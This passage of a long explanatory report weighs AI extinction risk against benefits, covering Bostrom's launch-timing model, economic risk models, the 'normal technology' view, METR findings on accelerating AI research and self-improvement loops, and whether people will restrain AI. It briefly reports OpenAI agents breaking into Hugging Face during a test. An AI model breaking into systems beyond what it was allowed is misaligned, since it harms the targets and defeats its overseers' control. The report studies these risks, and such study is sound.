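Andreessen fairly asks how anyone could test the pessimists' claim. Nielsen answers that any route to extinction we can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. The lack of a detailed scenario is therefore not very reassuring. But the same argument means that pessimists can't offer the detailed evidence that would normally persuade a sceptic.

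### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure ageing, each year of delay would deny some 60 million people the chance of a much longer life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many people to the dangers of AI, has built a model around this loss. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building AI to operating on a heart patient who might die in surgery but will die before long without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. An aligned superintelligence, he argues, could also lower other risks to humanity by helping to prevent wars and counter new bioweapons.

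His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If new medicine held everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they would have about 1,400. With *x* as the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The limit is this high because 1,400 years is so long. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

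Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The best time to launch is when the two effects balance:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *t* is the best number of years to wait before launching, *p* is the risk of launching today, and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ and *m*₁, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If *t* is negative, the best time to launch is now. The table gives some of his results.

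| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | wait 7 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | wait 8 months | wait 1.3 years | wait 1.7 years | wait 1.9 years |

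Long waits make sense here only when the risk is high and safety work is fairly slow. If safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting does little good, and if the work goes very fast, a short wait is enough.

Later versions of the model also assume that people care less about the distant future, that life after the launch might be twice as good, and that most people dislike gambling with their lives. If the risk that the launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is then 8.4 years, when the risk is still 20.6%. It's hard to imagine voters accepting that risk, but in this model taking it is better than dying of old age. In another version, safety research speeds up once there is a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before releasing it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor,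 slow to berth".

Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting by assuming a constant 1-in-40 yearly chance of death. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to only 62 million, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so they lose little from a delay of a few years. At the real death rate, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Old and seriously ill people have less time, and Bostrom accepts that the best date for them is earlier than for the young and healthy.

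He doesn't claim that the model settles what governments should do. Nobody can control the launch date precisely, and a clumsy pause might drive the work underground or become a permanent ban. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he recommends not fixating on the specific numbers and calls it "plausible" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the version on his website, he calls this "clear". In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless counts the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

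### How much risk is wealth worth?

Bostrom's high numbers come mostly from longer lives, while Jones starts with wealth alone. Jones asks how long people should use AI if it makes the economy grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year they use it. Jones made up the 1% for illustration.

The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with what a person consumes in a year. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States today at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at $40,000 per person, a ratio of roughly six. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. They should stop using the AI when the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10% ÷ 1%, or ten.

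How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call log utility, people have to become 55 times richer before the ratio rises from six to ten. That takes 40 years, with a one in three chance of extinction over that time. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the ratio reaches ten after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, growth divided by risk would be five. That is below the starting ratio of six, so people should not use the AI at all under either assumption.

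When each doubling of wealth adds half as much well-being as the last, well-being also has a ceiling. On Jones's numbers, the average American has already reached six-sevenths of it, so even infinite wealth would raise their well-being by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would bring part of that gain anyway. In a second model, where people face the whole risk once at the start, Jones finds that they would accept at most a 7% chance of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth.

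Longer lives change the result because that ceiling doesn't apply to them. Better medicine lowers a person's chance of dying and extinction risk raises it, so the two can be weighed against each other. With 10% growth and no medical progress, the highest extinction risk worth taking in the second model is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, it rises to 29%. In this model, the case for taking a large risk therefore rests mainly on better medicine rather than higher incomes.

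The details of such models are easy to get wrong. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Tom Houlden extended Jones's work to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing, and the corrected results support a pause in some cases.

### People not yet born

Bostrom's paper counts only people alive now, and his comparison with surgery is weakest here. A patient usually agrees to an operation, and other people live on if it goes wrong, whereas extinction would kill billions of people who never agreed to the risk and prevent any later generation from existing.

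Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future people count too, even a very long delay can be right as long as it lowers existential risk, but he deliberately left that perspective out of the 2026 paper. Including it changes the calculation because ordinary deaths don't end humanity. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the downside of a year's delay is the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity in that year. If that chance were 0.1%, the delay would be worthwhile whenever it lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points, rather than 0.8.

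*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against background dangers of this kind. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent, far below Bostrom's 97%, could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles, since they will die anyway if they wait too long.

Concern for the future can favour taking more risk. In Jones's model, giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. The higher figure partly reflects his assumption that birth rates stay the same, so the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example without this growth, he gets 50%.

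Both figures are based on the assumption that the total number of years people live is what matters. Someone who cares more about whether humanity continues at all would not accept either figure. Jones notes a related limit of his approach, which treats the death of 10% of people and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad, though many people think extinction is much worse.

### Could safer AI bring the same benefits?

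Some of the most impressive medical results of 2025 came from specialised AI systems, which few people expect to take over the world. In a randomised Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found in *The Lancet Digital Health* that AI-supported breast screening detected 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading work. Detecting more cancers doesn't necessarily save more lives, because some of them would never have caused harm.

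The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a drug against a deadly lung disease and to design the molecule. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* that lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on a placebo. The trial had only 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, so larger trials may well give a less hopeful result. How much credit AI deserves is also debatable, since chemists and doctors still had to make and test the drug.

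The benefits of more powerful systems are harder to separate from the dangers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found serious flaws in Firefox, which helps users if Mozilla fixes the flaws before criminals find them, but the same skill would be very useful to criminals. None of these benefits is nearly as large as the cures that Amodei predicts.

Bostrom agrees that good medicine from weaker AI would change his answer, because fewer people would die during the wait. If such medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, and the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, his formula would put the best wait at more than 15 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would then be below 4%. The effect is usually smaller in his more detailed models, but in a scenario with a 50% initial risk, a very large fall in the death rate still lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3.

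He doubts that such a fall will come soon, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people all over the world. Treatments that a superintelligence invents would probably need trials too, so the delay is not much of a reason to hurry towards building one. A better reason would be that ageing is too complicated for anything less than superintelligence to cure, but nobody knows whether it is. People who think so have some reason to accept a risk from the strongest systems, while people who expect weaker AI to make most of the progress against ageing can wait.

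## The case that AI will do neither

Optimists who expect AI to end disease and people who fear extinction mostly agree that AI will soon become far more capable than humans and then change the world quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed daily life without saving or destroying the world. They also object to assigning a probability to human extinction from AI.

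"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that thinking of it as a separate species is a mistake. AI can be normal in this sense and still be important. The paper offers this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. Someone can accept the description and still doubt the prediction, and most of the recent evidence bears on the prediction.

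### Invention is fast, adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the long process in which people adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the AI code editor as an example of a product, and people making simple apps for themselves as an example of early adoption.

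Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is historical. Electric generators barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods to benefit from electricity. Rules and caution slow adoption further where mistakes can kill people, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI use in those areas to lag decades behind what the technology can do. The caution is often justified. One widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it.

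They distrust benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, for a similar reason. GPT-4 did well on the American bar exam in 2023, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. In a May 2025 post, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no threshold of ability will bring sudden effects, not even artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do nearly everything people can.

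The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first but says it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. That seems right, because slow adoption delays the effects without limiting how large they become. People might hand over control to AI in 2060 instead of 2035. The delay would still be valuable, because governments and companies would have decades to learn from smaller accidents.

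### Is intelligence the same as power?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, depends on much more than intelligence. People today are hardly more intelligent than people were 10,000 years ago, but they are vastly more powerful because they have better tools, more knowledge and larger organisations. AI is another tool, so we should compare an AI system with people who have AI systems too. They are much more evenly matched than a machine and an unaided human.

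The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related point in an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. A machine couldn't be sure which of two untested drugs works just by thinking about it, for example. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that his own argument doesn't require an all-knowing machine. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that one will eventually overtake humans. He adds that Pinker has doubted further progress since 2019, around the time of GPT-2.

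Alexander is right that a machine could outdo people without knowing everything, but this doesn't settle how much power the extra intelligence would bring, which probably differs by field. Drug researchers have to wait for patients to get better or worse, whereas an AI system that writes or attacks software can run thousands of experiments in a day and see at once which ones worked. Pinker's limit is therefore weakest in hacking and in parts of AI research, which are also central to fears about losing control of AI.

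### Doubts about language models

Yann LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. LeCun, who has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, argues that language models learn mainly from text and so miss most of what a small child learns by watching and touching things. He thinks human-level AI needs a "world model", an internal picture of how things behave that lets a system predict the results of its actions. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he calls any estimate of doom a wild guess, but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

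LeCun has also made a mathematical argument. A language model writes one small piece of text, called a token, at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer will be correct about 90% of the time, but a 5,000-token answer will be correct less than 1% of the time.

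The weak point is the word "irretrievably", because newer systems, called reasoning models, work through a problem in many steps before answering and can often fix their own mistakes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's results for a model from late 2025, which had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person 27 minutes and 50% on tasks that take 4 hours and 49 minutes. If the chance of a fatal error were the same in every minute of work, the success rate would have fallen to 50% on tasks of about 84 minutes, less than a third of that length.

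These figures come from a small sample, and newer models have overtaken this one, but they suggest that errors don't accumulate the way LeCun's formula implies. They also help explain slow adoption, since few managers would leave a system unsupervised if it failed at one in five half-hour jobs.

Marcus, who wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", argues that language models mostly recognise patterns and become unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data. He wants developers to combine them with systems that follow explicit rules. The 81 previously unknown flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox are some evidence against a strong version of this claim, though new flaws often resemble old ones. The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to work that is hard to check. Engineers can quickly test whether a suspected flaw is real, but most human work has no such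 test.

Even if LeCun and Marcus are right about language models, they have not shown that superintelligence is impossible. Both recommend other methods, and LeCun's company is trying to develop one. If it succeeds, the limits of language models will only have delayed superintelligence.

### When ordinary rules are enough

The survival argument is very different if no AI system ever becomes overwhelmingly powerful, because rival states wouldn't have to agree in time. One country could regulate badly and survive to correct its mistake. Car safety developed this way, with seat belts and crash tests arriving only after many people had died. According to a course page from Aalborg University, Denmark could then rely more on adapting its existing rules.

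Narayanan and Kapoor favour a policy they call "resilience", which means making society better at absorbing and repairing harm. For example, finding and fixing software flaws faster helps whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI system. As oliviahelens summarises their position, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies, for instance, would leave everyone dependent on those companies.

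All of this is compatible with regulating AI. In a review in Jotwell, an online journal, a legal scholar points out that the argument doesn't apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, thinks people are much more likely to use AI to oppress and kill one another than AI is to wipe out humanity. He argues that an AI system powerful enough to end humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight back with comparably powerful systems of their own. The first argument is little more than a hope, since intelligent people can be cruel and we can infer very little about a machine's goals from its intelligence. The second works only if the friendly systems are about as strong as the hostile ones and remain under human control.

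Some sceptics distrust the people who get to define the problem. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists treat people in the industry as the experts, whether they promise wonders or warn of doom. Her criticism of the coverage is fair, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. The warnings are also poor advertising, since, as Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out, they could lead politicians to halt data centres just as AI companies need to grow and sell shares.

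### Has progress stayed ordinary?

Benchmarks have become less useful for testing the prediction because models now do so well on them. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warnings about benchmarks, but it also poses a problem for them, since the tests saturated only because the models had improved so much.

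The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. In its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grows about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, finds that three of four measures of progress sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, roughly what we would expect if developers had found one important new method. If AI were improving itself in an ever faster loop, the line should keep bending upwards.

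METR's report of November 2026 is harder to explain in this way. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, so this speed-up comes on top of most of the earlier one. The true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to the passages in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is confident that the company did not achieve this by speeding up the growth of the computing power it uses to train models.

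There are reasons to treat the estimate with caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

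Other evidence suggests that outsiders had underestimated the change. METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Zvi notes that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times when METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. People who judge progress only by released products will therefore notice a speed-up late.

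### The missing proof of a loop

AI can speed up AI research without starting a self-sustaining loop. If AI makes research 10% more productive, and each gain leads to better models that add another gain 0.7 times as large, the total levels off at about 33%. If each gain were at least as large as the last, the total would keep growing without limit. Scarce computing power and harder research problems reduce the size of each new gain, while models that take over more of the work increase it. In July 2026 METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper that models whether this feedback could sustain itself, but the public data from Anthropic don't settle the question.

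In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. In May, in its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) had already cautioned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

A twelvefold gain for individuals could also amount to a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole project would go about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the project would go only 2.2 times as fast. This is the normal-technology argument applied to a single company: the slowest parts of the work limit the overall speed. The argument no longer applies if AI takes over the slow parts too.

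In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, though development could by default accelerate further. METR found no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about the possible bottlenecks several times and are not confident.

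The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its timeline forward by five months after METR's report. It now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027 and gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Even if AI gains that ability by then, adoption would still take years if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

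### Who adopts AI quickly

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption includes an August 2024 study of American adults. About 40% had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The figures fit their view well, but AI agents that could work alone for hours hardly existed then, so people may use AI much more heavily now.

AI companies are the most troubling exception to slow adoption. Benzinga reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software. Anthropic can use a new model without waiting for a product launch or a cautious customer, and its staff already know how to work with one. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance depends on the third stage being slow, but that stage is therefore very short in the one place where a self-improvement loop would begin.

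AI can also cause harm before it is released as a product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so rules that covered only products on sale would not have prevented the attack. A supporter of the normal-technology view can reply that Hugging Face survived and that companies can learn from the incident, as they have from other accidents. That is reasonable for attacks of that size, but less so if the next systems are much stronger.

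Someone who largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor may still see a substantial risk of catastrophe. If they think there is an 80% chance that AI is a normal technology, and a one in four chance of catastrophe if it isn't, their overall estimate is 5%, the same as the median in the 2023 survey of researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that drastic precautions have downsides in the more likely case that AI is normal, and they want governments to prioritize reducing the uncertainty. METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks would help with that, but Anthropic redacted it. McCandlish says that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

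## The argument that people will restrain AI because they want to live

The survival argument matters most if AI is not a normal technology and could become powerful enough to destroy humanity. Its supporters expect people to restrain AI in time because almost everyone wants to live, including the people who run companies and countries.

### Who makes the argument

Geoffrey Hinton, who has spent years warning about AI, makes one of the best-known versions of this argument. He accepts that countries compete over AI and want different things from it, but says none of them wants machines to take over. In July 2025 he told a Chinese interviewer that preventing AI from replacing humans was the "one core consensus" that could unite all nations, according to Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025). Russia Matters' *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From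 AI, First Prevent Cold War* quotes an earlier remark in which he called it his "one hope" that the United States and China would see they are "all in the same boat". He cited the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent.

The argument doesn't require rivals to like or trust each other. A dictator has as much reason to fear an AI takeover as an elected president does, since it would end his rule even if it left him alive.

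Hinton also makes a fairly modest request. He suggested in Shanghai that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone, as Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reports. He hopes to give AI something like "maternal instincts", so that it truly cares about people, and in an interview with GZERO Media (2025) he described this as an area where governments might agree. Neither side would lose its place in the race by sharing such a method. But neither would have to slow down, so this cooperation helps only if somebody finds a method that works. Restraining AI would require much greater sacrifices from both sides, and we can't tell from their common interest in avoiding a takeover whether they would make them.

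The columnist Thomas Friedman is more confident. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, he predicts that AI will force the US and China to cooperate more deeply than ever before, because "they will have no choice". The danger is a good reason for them to cooperate, but countries have often failed to do what they badly needed to do.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Steven Pinker trusts engineers to restrain AI. His advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off is "Don't build one." He finds it absurd that engineers gifted enough to create such a machine would give it control of the world without testing it. He points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century, as people came to value human life more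 highly and governments and engineers learned from accident statistics.

That record is impressive, but nobody could learn from extinction in the same way. It is also much easier to persuade people not to build a machine they know will kill them than one with perhaps a 10% chance of killing everyone and a good chance of making its owner rich.

Pinker has since conceded part of this. In a September 2026 open letter to Scott Alexander, he still thought people were exaggerating the danger of extinction. But *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he admitted he had underestimated language models and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He now recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight and legal accountability, which differs from relying on the builders' own caution.

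### What "wanting to live" means

People who make the survival argument tend to treat several motives as one. Fear is the instinct that makes us jump back from a snake before we think. A reasoned interest in staying alive makes people wear seat belts and take blood pressure tablets, though few feel afraid as they do so. Concern for the species is the wish for humanity to continue after our own death. People can feel this concern strongly without expecting to benefit from it, as a 90-year-old might, and they can be terrified of dying without feeling it at all.

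In a short forum post, *Human Nature, ASI alignment and Extinction*, Tagle Díaz (2025) argues that evolution has made people look after themselves and their closest relatives but not humanity as a whole, so the builders of superintelligence won't slow down. He offers no evidence and admits that he knows little about human evolution. His argument also needs another step, because extinction would kill the builders and their relatives too. To explain why selfish people might carry on anyway, we need to know how much they think their own decisions change the risk.

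### Does fear respond to a danger like this?

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) notes that people usually judge risks by personal experience, emotion or imagination, citing the psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber among others. Nobody has experienced extinction. Slovic's best-known work is about how people grow numb to large losses, so that their distress doesn't rise in proportion to the number of deaths. Weber has argued that people have a limited supply of worry, and that a new worry tends to push out an old one. Both ideas suggest that people would react weakly to the risk of extinction from AI.

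Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, thinks people reason about extinction in a separate part of their minds. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the book's online supplement, includes his 2006 observation that people who would never dream of hurting a child will calmly suggest that humanity may not deserve to survive. This is only one campaigner's impression, but there is some support for it. In three surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 66% to 70% of participants said human extinction within 100 years would be bad, fewer than one in ten said it would be good, and between a fifth and just over a quarter said it would be neither.

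Fear may do more to restrain AI after an accident. Hinton said in November 2026 that AI's "Chernobyl" might come that year or the next, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). He had in mind a worldwide power cut, or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. He thinks people would recover and that the shock would bring the world's leaders to their senses, "except Trump". Relying on this is risky because nobody can choose how severe the accident will be.

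People can sometimes become afraid of AI without a disaster. Prospect points out that Jacob Coxon said nothing new when he resigned from Anthropic, since Bostrom and others had given similar warnings for years. His posts still set off a frenzied debate, perhaps because people were already uneasy about how fast AI was advancing. So their fear seems to depend more on vivid events and people than on any change in the probability of disaster.

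Frightened people also don't necessarily cooperate. Someone who wants to live might stock a bunker instead of supporting a treaty. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* quotes a passage in which Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people have to focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey doesn't show whether expecting disaster made them more selfish, and the end of a way of life is not the same as extinction.

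### How much people care about the species

Psychologists have measured concern for the species more directly. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. As expected, most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dead or that between 80% and 100% dead. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, but only the second includes the loss of humanity's whole future. People who chose the second therefore considered extinction uniquely bad.

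Only 23% of the British and 19% of the American participants who had given the expected ranking did so. To find out why, Schubert and colleagues gave other randomly chosen groups different versions of the question.

| Version of the question | British adults who found extinction uniquely bad | American adults who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
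| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors would have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The American result for the infertility version could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. Most people think first of the victims, and many of them consider humanity's long future only when somebody brings it up. Oxford students were not very different, with 37% finding extinction uniquely bad in the basic version.

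This only slightly weakens the selfish version of the survival argument, because a person who wants to live has nearly as much reason to prevent a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity as one that kills everyone. But it gives us more reason to doubt that people will accept large sacrifices for generations they will never meet.

Coleman and colleagues ran five studies between July 2022 and March 2024 to test what people would give up to prevent extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. The median American said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. In a separate survey, 251 Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness,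 and law and order, and above transport and car crashes.

The wording mattered here too. When the question mentioned no other issue, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. They also thought the world should spend 11% of its income on it, compared with the 2% they believed it spends now (both medians). People evidently care about preventing extinction, but they give it less priority when they have to weigh it against needs such as hospitals and schools.

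Two experiments tested ways to change these priorities. In one, half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction at which they would make preventing it the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave preventing extinction about the same priority against other issues as before. In the other, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. This training did not change their priorities either, and it lowered their estimates of the chance of extinction.

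Data from Coleman and colleagues give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. On the same seven-point scale, participants who received no special preparation leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in the first experiment and slightly towards other issues in the second. The lead-up to the question may have affected their answers more than the researchers' lessons affected other participants' answers. All five studies predate the events of 2026 and asked about extinction in general, so people may answer differently about AI now.

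Someone who gives healthcare a higher priority than extinction risk may still very much want to live. A 5% chance of extinction over a century is about 0.05% a year, whereas ordinary causes kill nearly 0.8% of the world's population every year. At those rates, anyone who cares only about their own survival should worry far more about heart disease than about extinction. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade reverses the comparison, because it comes to at least 1% a year. Wanting to live can therefore be enough to make AI a priority, but only for people who think the danger is large and close.

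### Why people who believe in the danger still build

The founders of AI companies should be the best test of the argument, because several of them have said that the danger is large. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI shortly after calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, kept building AI after putting the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

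A common reason for building AI despite its dangers is that somebody else would do it anyway. Elon Musk said in June 2025 that he had been slow to work on AI because he didn't want to make *The Terminator* real. Then he realised that it was happening with or without him, and decided, "I'd rather be a participant." Hinton similarly estimates that without him, AI might have arrived "a week or two" later, so he doesn't feel very guilty (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*).

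Others thought they would be more careful than their rivals. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby describes this pattern in an interview with Mounk, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. DeepMind's scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Altman then planned OpenAI as a more responsible alternative to DeepMind, and a group that considered OpenAI unsafe left to start Anthropic. The founders may have been sincere, but each new company added a competitor, and their concern about the danger helped create the race that now makes it so hard for any of them to stop.

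Hinton has spoken of the thrill of discovery, which he thinks scientists can't resist even when the implications worry them. He is harsher about company heads, believing that Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks but would "rather have the money", as TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* reports. Hinton can't know their motives, though, and Musk's own explanation sounds more like fatalism than greed.

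A few people are not sure that human extinction would be so terrible. The AI pioneer Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Someone who holds that view may still want to live, but has less reason than most people to make sacrifices for the species.

Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on habit and optimism than on money and competition, which they think people overrate as explanations. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. Dario Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, at least 10,000 times as high, and added that this leaves a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine. People who hear such numbers at work every day may stop finding them shocking. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that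 some founders accept the arguments without really feeling them, and never imagine their own friends and children dead. This is plausible but hard to test, because it is a guess about other people's feelings.

Founders are also a biased sample of the people who believe in the danger, because anyone who concluded that nobody should build superintelligence had no reason to start a company to build it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon resigned. Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI announced it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. So belief in the danger does sometimes make people hold back. But a company can replace a researcher who resigns, and customers can turn to another company if one withholds a model.

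### When one person's choice hardly matters

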